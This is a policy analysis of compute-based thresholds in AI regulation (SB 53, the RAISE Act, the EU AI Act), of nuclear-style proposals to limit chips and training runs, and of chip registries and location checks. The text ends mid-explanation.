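California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first state law to require standardized disclosures on AI safety and transparency, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in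 the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering topics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

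Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and it may use "multiple-tiered thresholds" to do so. California thus leaves any finer grading of models to the companies, which can base it on tests of what a model can do.

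New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original version combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. Legislators replaced the cost test with California's revenue test.

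The duties are also close to California's. Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

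| Regime | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological data; 10²⁰ per second for clusters | None | Commerce secretary |
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP (indicative) and 10²⁵ FLOP | None | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year, for the fuller duties | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
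| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year, for the fuller duties | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from the new state office from 2028 |

Only the EU sorts models into tiers by training compute, with more duties above the second threshold than above the first, so in this respect its law is the closest to uranium categories. The two state laws each have one compute threshold. New York's requirements, which the law firm Davis Polk calls "two-tiered", add duties based on the developer's revenue. A company with $600 million in revenue that trains a model with just over 10²⁶ operations therefore has heavier duties than a company with $400 million that trains one with 10²⁷. The 2023 order had separate general and biological thresholds, but both triggered the same reports.

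California does not require a published model report to state the model's training compute. An outsider who suspects that a developer has crossed the threshold without saying so would have to rely on estimates, a whistleblower or an investigation. The legislature seems to have seen the problem, since it requires the Department of Technology's first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, to take into account whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

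Both state laws also face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who make the most developed case for these thresholds, begin by conceding that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean greater risk, but each of these links is imperfect.

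Heim and Koessler defend training-compute thresholds for practical reasons. A developer can easily calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Using less compute to stay below the threshold generally makes the model worse. Cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Larger training runs also cost more, so a high threshold excludes most small companies and universities. At an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

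They conclude from this that a crude measure that is easy to calculate should trigger only inexpensive duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They would let regulators require some precautions based on compute alone, such as protecting the weights during training, as long as the developer can drop any that the tests show are unnecessary.

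Other regulators use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although a platform's size does not prove that it is harmful.

Heim and Koessler judged that the 2023 order and the AI Act mostly followed this approach. The EU's duty to reduce risks goes beyond notification and testing, but they suggested that the code of practice could vary the required measures according to test results.

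A threshold set above the compute used to train any existing model, like the one in the 2023 order, focuses regulators on new and unpredictable models but may miss a dangerous one already in use. A lower threshold gives a margin of safety but burdens more developers. People also disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall over time, since better methods let developers do more with less compute.

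### Objections to the filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, published a widely cited critique of compute thresholds in July 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes it for policymakers. Better data, fine-tuning and new model designs can all improve a model without a matching increase in training compute. According to the primer, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, performs better than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

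That comparison is based on parameter counts, so it is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems. A much smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one, as the Commission's Models A and C show. But the primer also lists methods that improve a model after training, and these weaken the connection between training compute and capability.

Cohere's second objection is that a model's capability does not determine its risk. The same model could search a historical archive or summarize patients' medical notes, and a mistake in the medical summary would matter far more. In its primer, Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the power goes to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Cohere also warns that developers could stay just below a threshold and improve their models by other means, and that focusing on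 hypothetical future risks could divert safety staff from present ones such as bias and misinformation.

Heim and Koessler largely agree with Hooker about the hospital. They would regulate such uses directly, whatever the model's training compute, and they note that the AI Act already does so. They disagree with Hooker mainly about what a threshold is for. If a threshold only selects models for testing, the tests can clear a harmless model above it, but nobody has to test a dangerous model below it.

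Cohere proposes thresholds that change as AI advances, for example by selecting the models that score highest on regularly updated tests. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, replies that someone would first have to run the tests on every new model, which many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford. Other measures, such as the number of users, become available only after release. The article appeared soon after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, and questioned whether regulation should depend on compute and cost at all.

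Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it develops language models and would have to comply with such rules. Its most practical recommendation was to set clearer standards for counting compute, and the Commission supplied many of them in its guidelines a year later.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A stronger objection emerged in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Such models often perform better with more time to think, and that thinking uses compute after training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) argues that this undermines thresholds based on training compute. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that its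 training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The change also affects which training compute should be counted. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by 2025 industry observers put all training after pre-training at 10 to 20 percent of the total and expected the share to grow. The EU and the two states count this later training, which now looks like the better choice.

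Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a legal definition has to settle, such as whether a developer should count a stretch of training twice if the run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether all use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning while people use it. They expect states to answer differently, so the same model might be covered in one state but not in another. California and New York have avoided this for now by adopting nearly identical definitions, but neither is as detailed as the Commission's guidelines.

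Their alternative is to regulate the companies at the forefront of AI development. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company's duties would extend to all its risky activities, including how it guards valuable research secrets and whether it screens employees who could sabotage its systems. US financial regulation often works this way, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

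A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the forefront that any such attempt would be obvious.

The spending threshold also has a gap. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million per run, a company could train 14 models with 10²⁶ operations each in a year for less than $1 billion. Salaries and experiments would push most such companies over the threshold sooner, but an efficient newcomer could train a model that California's law covers and still be exempt from a law based on spending.

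Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a mixed approach as a step toward their proposal, in which training a large model brings a company under the law and the law's duties then apply to the company's wider conduct. California and New York have since adopted laws close to this. They combine a compute threshold with a revenue test and require large developers to describe their internal governance, security and own use of their models.

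However, most duties in both laws concern frontier models. If a large developer releases a small reasoning model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it does not have to publish a transparency report for it. California encourages developers to report safety incidents involving such models but does not require it. A law based fully on Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal could cover the small model because a large developer made it.

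Neither approach would work well if dangerous capabilities spread to many small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer beyond investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. California's legislature expressed the same concern in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

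## International proposals that treat AI chips like enriched uranium

Laws in the EU, California and New York regulate AI developers, but none bans a training run because of its size. Some researchers want international controls, including bans, modeled on the rules for nuclear material. They agree that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and hard to make, but disagree about which step in AI development corresponds to enrichment. The two plans that would ban large training runs set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

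In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged the UN Security Council to license the most advanced AI like nuclear power (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). Earlier that month, a candidate for UN secretary-general had called for regulation of AI like that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The two models differ because national regulators license power stations, while treaties and international inspections restrict the spread of weapons.

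### Which step corresponds to enrichment

Sastry and colleagues set out the comparison in an appendix to their 2024 paper. Mining yields a uranium concentrate called yellowcake, which is then enriched into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which are then used to train models whose capability is below or above some level. In this comparison, chips correspond to unenriched uranium, training to enrichment, and highly capable models to highly enriched uranium.

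They first argue that AI and nuclear technology both depend on a physical input that is difficult and expensive to produce, and that the resulting products have both safe and harmful uses. They add that governments have controlled the nuclear input for decades through accounting, export restrictions and inspections. In that time few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and there has been no nuclear terrorism. They say only that nuclear controls "likely deserve some credit" for this record, and conclude that governments may want to track chips in a similar way, from the factory to the data center. Given that limited claim, their argument is a reason to try such a system rather than a prediction that it would work.

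They think chips may be easier to control in one respect. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas a single company performs some of the steps in making AI chips.

They also list ways the comparison fails. A capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium, so an inspector can infer less about its purpose. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border. The nuclear rules are themselves a patchwork that developed over decades, mostly in response to crises, and governments still dispute them.

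The most serious difference is that people can use a finished model without the chips that trained it. Information about nuclear weapons has often not been enough for a country to build one, because the country still needs the material, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, someone with moderate expertise can use the model. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls in place before such weights are widely available.

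They concede in a footnote that a chip is not the material that training transforms. That material is data, and the chip processes it. A chip is therefore more like a single centrifuge in an enrichment plant, and a data center is more like the plant.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) places enrichment a step earlier, comparing making chips to enriching uranium, so a finished chip corresponds to enriched uranium.

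The choice of analogy affects where a graded limit would apply. If making chips is like enrichment, the grade is a property of the chip, such as its total processing performance, and an official can check it before a sale. If training is like enrichment, the grade belongs to the training run or the model, and someone has to monitor how the chips are used after delivery. If chips are like centrifuges, which have no enrichment level of their own, regulators need to know how many a site has and what they produce.

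### Keeping chips from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues state that the main goal of "compute security" is to treat advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. Their argument has three premises:

1. The amount of computing largely determines what an AI system can do. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests.
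2. Chips are physical goods from a concentrated industry, so governments can control them more easily than data or algorithms.
3. Export controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials have helped make catastrophes with such weapons rare.

They conclude that governments should know where each high-end chip is and keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They also want developers to protect model weights against theft, because a terrorist group could still use a model someone else had trained. And they want an international agreement against releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists.

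Sellers would apply for a license that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record might be exempt if they notified the authorities of every resale or move. Officers would visit data centers to check the chips against the declared inventory, and would verify the disposal of chips that owners had reported as broken or obsolete.

This part of the plan has no numerical grades. It divides chips into high-end chips, which are subject to licensing, and all others. Despite the comparison with uranium, this structure is closer to the single threshold for enriched lithium.

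The plan also has no international cap on training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect major powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project aimed at dominance, a standoff they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still see room for cooperation on chips. The United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. They argue that China might similarly guard its chips if the United States guarded its own.

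Hendrycks and colleagues also would not adopt Bengio's proposal to copy nuclear licensing for AI developers, because best practices in AI safety can change every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to identify new ones. They suggest instead making developers presumptively liable for part of the damage when someone uses their systems to cause serious harm.

### An IAEA for AI and an agreement on chips

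*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) extends the comparison to institutions. The UN secretary-general and others had called for an IAEA for AI in 2023, but without a substantive proposal. Belfield, who also co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues, proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. It would develop safety standards, monitor whether countries met them, and help more countries benefit from AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency as the NPT supports the IAEA. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

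Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing more computing power. A handful of companies in the United States and allied countries control the supply of the necessary chips, and new generations of chips arrive so quickly that no country can rely on a stockpile for long. Governments also do not want other countries to train unsafe models or to undercut their rules with laxer ones. Belfield concludes that access to chips can be the reward for accepting international oversight.

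The plan has one compute threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, which would rise over time. Developers would notify their own government of training runs above it and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might later require a risk assessment, or even their approval, before the run. The agency would start by helping national regulators agree on standards, then monitor compliance, and only much later try inspecting data centers. Belfield notes that the IAEA was founded in 1957, but its model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s.

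Belfield sees three main drawbacks. The agreement would give excluded countries a reason to smuggle chips or build their own industry. It would allow only some countries to have a powerful technology, a long-standing complaint about the NPT. And it could antagonize China, since the agency would probably consist of US allies. The reply to the last point is that US export controls had already denied China advanced chips since October 2022, and the agreement would give it a way to regain access.

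That incentive has weakened since January 2026, when the United States began considering licenses for H200 sales to China on conditions unrelated to China's oversight of AI. A government that can get chips this way has less reason to admit inspectors.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed plan with graded limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

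Scher and colleagues start from the premise that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of this is unacceptable. They argue that governments cannot wait for a dangerous model and then stop, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If only cautious countries stopped, others would carry on. Developing the most advanced AI also requires thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. Scher and colleagues conclude that the United States and China should lead a worldwide ban on large training runs, lasting for decades if necessary.

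The draft allows new training runs of up to 10²² FLOP without permission, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and bans larger ones. An international technical body could authorize exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology. Operations on 8-bit numbers count in full, so a developer could not stay below a limit by switching to shorter numbers.

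These bands are the closest match to uranium grades in any of the proposals, except that a run in the top band, above 10²⁴ FLOP, would normally be illegal even under close inspection, whereas a country may hold highly enriched uranium under strict safeguards.

The ban would begin at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and at one five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above that threshold in mid-2025. They set it below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, to leave a margin for better training methods. Their precedents for caps below current levels are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap ships, and the START treaty of 1991, which made the United States and the Soviet Union give up thousands of warheads.

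People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit. Many developers have already published their models' weights, and no government could recall every copy. The draft therefore limits further training of any existing model to 10²³ FLOP.

A separate threshold applies to hardware. Any linked group of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The memory limit would make it harder to spread an illegal run across many small sites. Chips count as linked if they are in the same place, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked by their owner to work together.

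Scher and colleagues derive the figure of 16 partly from the training limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared group of that size could easily reach the monitored band, but an illegal run would be impractical. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing begins at about 758 H100s, some 47 times as many.

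Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Even so, they say the threshold might have to fall to eight chips.

### Who would verify the draft agreement

Each government would have 120 days to find the covered groups of chips in its territory, move them to declared sites where necessary, and register them. Private companies could still own the chips. The technical body would coordinate continuous monitoring of their use, and owners would have to switch them off if monitoring could not provide enough assurance.

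For a training run in the middle band, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Under the draft, either of two rival governments could block a run in the other's territory or in a third country. This goes well beyond nuclear safeguards, in which IAEA inspectors check a plant's accounts but do not decide whether it may operate. The two governments would also be the first members of the council that oversees the technical body, each with a veto. The technical body's head could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

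The draft would also restrict research on better AI methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually for ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a compute limit effective.

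They call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They therefore propose starting with transparency measures and adding stricter ones in stages.

### Aguirre's caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, set out another plan in 2025. His *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, compares large amounts of computation with enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Aguirre adds that chips should be easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build security features into them. From these points, and the premise that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, he concludes that governments should put a hard cap on computation and could enforce it through a handful of large companies.

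The plan would limit both the total compute behind a model's output and the speed at which the model runs. It would require reporting above 10²⁵ FLOP of total compute and ban anything above 10²⁷. For speed, it would require reporting above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and ban anything above 10²⁰. At 16-bit precision, about 1,000 H100s would reach the reporting threshold for speed, and about 100,000 would reach the cap.

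Aguirre counts compute more broadly than the EU does. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a distilled model's total would include the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, which the EU lets developers leave out. The total would not include training runs that developers abandoned on human judgment.

The appendixes also sort models into five risk tiers, but only the top one, where training is banned, depends on compute. The other four depend on whether a model is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. GPT-4, which Aguirre rates as strong only in generality, would face no requirements for training. A developer would have to register a model strong in two of the three, and would need an approved safety and security plan before training one strong in all three. Regulators would have to judge these qualities case by case.

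The United States would act first, asking companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap and registering runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would then negotiate with China and other countries that can make advanced chips. A new agency, modeled on the IAEA, would receive reports of computing use from the companies responsible for the hardware and eventually from the hardware itself. The agency could propose lower limits as methods improved, or higher ones if developers could prove their systems were safe.

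The table gives the numerical limits in the three plans that have them.

| Plan | Measure | Threshold or band | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement of 2025 | Compute for training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | None |
| Draft agreement of 2025 | Compute for training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval, monitoring |
| Draft agreement of 2025 | Compute for training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
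| Draft agreement of 2025 | Compute for further training of an existing model | 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Advance report, approval, monitoring |
| Draft agreement of 2025 | Compute for further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Draft agreement of 2025 | Capacity of a linked group of chips | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | None, unless the owner combines groups or trains illegally |
| Draft agreement of 2025 | Capacity of a linked group of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Declared site, registration, monitoring |
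| Aguirre's plan | Total compute behind a model's output | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Report |
| Aguirre's plan | Total compute behind a model's output | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban |
| Aguirre's plan | Speed at which a model runs | Above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Report |
| Aguirre's plan | Speed at which a model runs | Above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Ban |
| International AI Agency | Compute for training a model | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Notice and safety tests; later a risk assessment and perhaps approval |

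Scher and colleagues would begin their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP because they want to stop general AI from becoming more capable at all. Aguirre would set his cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the compute used for Grok 4, to prevent runaway superintelligence, and would rely on liability and licensing to deal with less extreme systems. He accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to stop every model that could seriously disrupt society. The dispute over uranium covers a much smaller range, with critics wanting to lower the limit from 20 percent to about 12. Nuclear specialists are arguing about a known danger, whereas nobody knows how much training compute would produce a superintelligence.

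### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some opponents reject the premise that AI poses a comparable danger. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes Huang as saying that fears of existential threats were "not grounded on science". He did not oppose all regulation. In *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026), he pointed to civil and criminal liability and said that laboratories running unsafe experiments should close. Nvidia would lose sales under most of these plans, but whatever Huang's motive, a worldwide ban is hard to justify if ordinary liability is enough. Scher and colleagues would answer that liability cannot compensate anyone for human extinction, so even a modest probability of it justifies prevention.

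That reply depends on governments accepting the probability. Critics of an IAEA for AI have argued that the main powers agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 and have no such agreement on AI. Belfield replied in 2024 that governments already agreed to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models would supply better evidence. But governments that agree a technology matters for security can also compete for it, so their agreement does not show that they would accept limits.

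Another objection is that software spreads too easily. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible but points out that training one takes costly equipment and a lot of electricity. This answers the objection for training but not for models whose weights are already public, which is why other proposals also call for limits on releasing weights or on further training.

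The IAEA's record is also disputed. Belfield cites a critic who wrote in 2023 that the agency had "already failed" as a model, and replies that by most assessments it has been remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and detecting violations. Iran's case gives some support to both views, because inspectors measured its enriched uranium precisely while they had access but could not make Iran readmit them. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in July 2026 that he opposed global control of AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

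If inspectors lost access, the consequences could come sooner for AI than for uranium. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. The limit includes a safety margin, so passing it would not by itself create a dangerous model, but the same chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips gives other countries little time to respond if one breaks the agreement, and that destroying the chips and their supply chain might extend that time to a decade or more. They would still keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and rely on inspections backed by sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a project that violates the agreement.

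Chinese critics object to control by a small group of countries. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) describes a commentary in the state-run Guangming Daily by Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The commentary is a scholar's argument, not a government proposal, although the article's headline attributes the demand to Beijing. Liao favors rules centered on the United Nations and opposes exclusive blocs in chips and computing, which he says split supply chains and divide global innovation. His objection applies directly to Belfield's agency of US allies. The draft agreement would include China as a joint leader, but most other countries would have no veto and could buy chips only if they joined.

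Strict verification also raises fears of surveillance and state power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to centralize chips, monitor training and track researchers. They answer that superintelligence could give a few company leaders far more power, with fewer checks. Aguirre answers that oversight could rely on usage data from a few large companies, without access to models or their training data. This is more plausible for his thresholds than for the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s, which would cover many universities and small companies.

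The proposers also disagree about whether a ban could last. Several months before Scher and colleagues' draft appeared, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid. Without verification, they wrote, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Scher and colleagues address verification with declared sites, inspectors and the two powers' own intelligence services. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to accept a halt despite the military incentive once they understand that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten their own country too.

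## Chip registries and location checks

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on AI chips unless they know where the chips are. The United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, has only part of that information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that license applications and export filings at the Bureau of Industry and Security show the total a customer has received over time, but not what is on its premises today. Researchers want to fill this gap with a registry of chips and electronic checks on each chip's location.

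### What a registry would record

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the bureau keep a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners, ideally covering resales between foreign countries as well as exports from the United States. They do not list every entry, but based on the export documents they describe and other proposals, such as Hendrycks and colleagues' licensing plan, the registry would look roughly like this.

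| Stage | What the registry would record | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, model and the chip's electronic identity | Chip designer |
| Assembly and first sale | The server that contains the chip, and its buyer | Server builder or distributor |
| Export | License, destination, recipient and declared use | Exporter |
| Installation | Data center and date of arrival | Operator |
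| Resale or move | New owner and location | Seller and buyer |
| Failure or disposal | Date of removal and proof of destruction | Owner, with spot checks by inspectors |

The middle rows would be the hardest to fill in. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and many from resellers, which are small, numerous and spread around the world. Under current law, Nvidia is liable for what a reseller does with its chips only if it knows the reseller plans to divert them, although it cannot legally ignore warning signs. US export law also binds foreign resellers, but Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of them, and some governments, might not cooperate with a registry.

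A chip registry would resemble material accounting for uranium, but without measurement error, because inspectors can count chips one by one. If a data center is 100 chips short, either the chips are gone or the records are wrong, and the registry would list the serial numbers of those 100 chips.

Serial numbers can be forged, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them as a first screen and then having a powered-on chip prove its identity electronically. The records would also need constant updating. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would report about 450 replacements a year.

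Chips sold before the registry existed are a larger problem. Barnett (2026) judges in *The Closing Window* that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records. A registry that began with new production would become more complete as old chips wore out, but for several years it would cover few of the chips most likely to be in the wrong hands.

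### Asking for chips back

Avellar and Grunewald would pick chips at random from the registry and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check it and return it. Because the deadline is short, a chip that arrives on time was probably already in the country. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or an inspection.

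The IAEA's formula for sampling drums of uranium gives a rough estimate of how many requests this would take. If 100 of the 2,000 chips at a data center were missing, the bureau would have to ask for about 46 chips for a 90 percent chance of naming at least one missing chip. If only 10 were missing, it would have to ask for about 411.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the requests would add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centers already make. But at a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, a site with 2,000 chips replaces only nine, so 46 requests would be about five times the usual number of replacements. Two requests a year would be a light burden, but they would have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing that 100 chips were missing. The method therefore works better as a deterrent across many sites, or as a test of one suspicious site, than as a regular audit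 of every data center.

### Two investigations

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was a co-founder of the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarize it, alleges that the conspirators also used deception during an on-site inspection. If that is true, a registry entry and an inspector's count could both have shown the servers in their approved location after they had left for China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should confirm who is showing them around and test whether the equipment works. IAEA inspectors measure the contents of drums to guard against similar deception.

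The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing capacity to Chinese customers, shows how slowly officials work without a registry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives a timeline from the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after identifying a possible chip diversion, but did not request Nvidia's records until May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents checked a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal inquiry. In its public statement, it accused neither Nvidia nor anyone at Commerce of wrongdoing.

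With a registry, investigators could have looked up Megaspeed's declared chips on the first day and taken the list to Singapore. But Megaspeed rented out its chips, and a chip that stays in its data center passes every location check, no matter who uses it. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Finding such use requires the data center's customer records, which operators now have a reason to keep because of the November 2026 export rule.

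Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that the company had complied with export controls. He planned to say in his opening statement that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Smuggling can occur even if Nvidia complied, because a seller may follow the rules and still not know where its chips are two resales later.

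### How a location check works

Advanced AI chips contain a unique secret key. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a fresh request. The chip signs the request with its key and sends it back, and the server confirms the signature and times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometers per second, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

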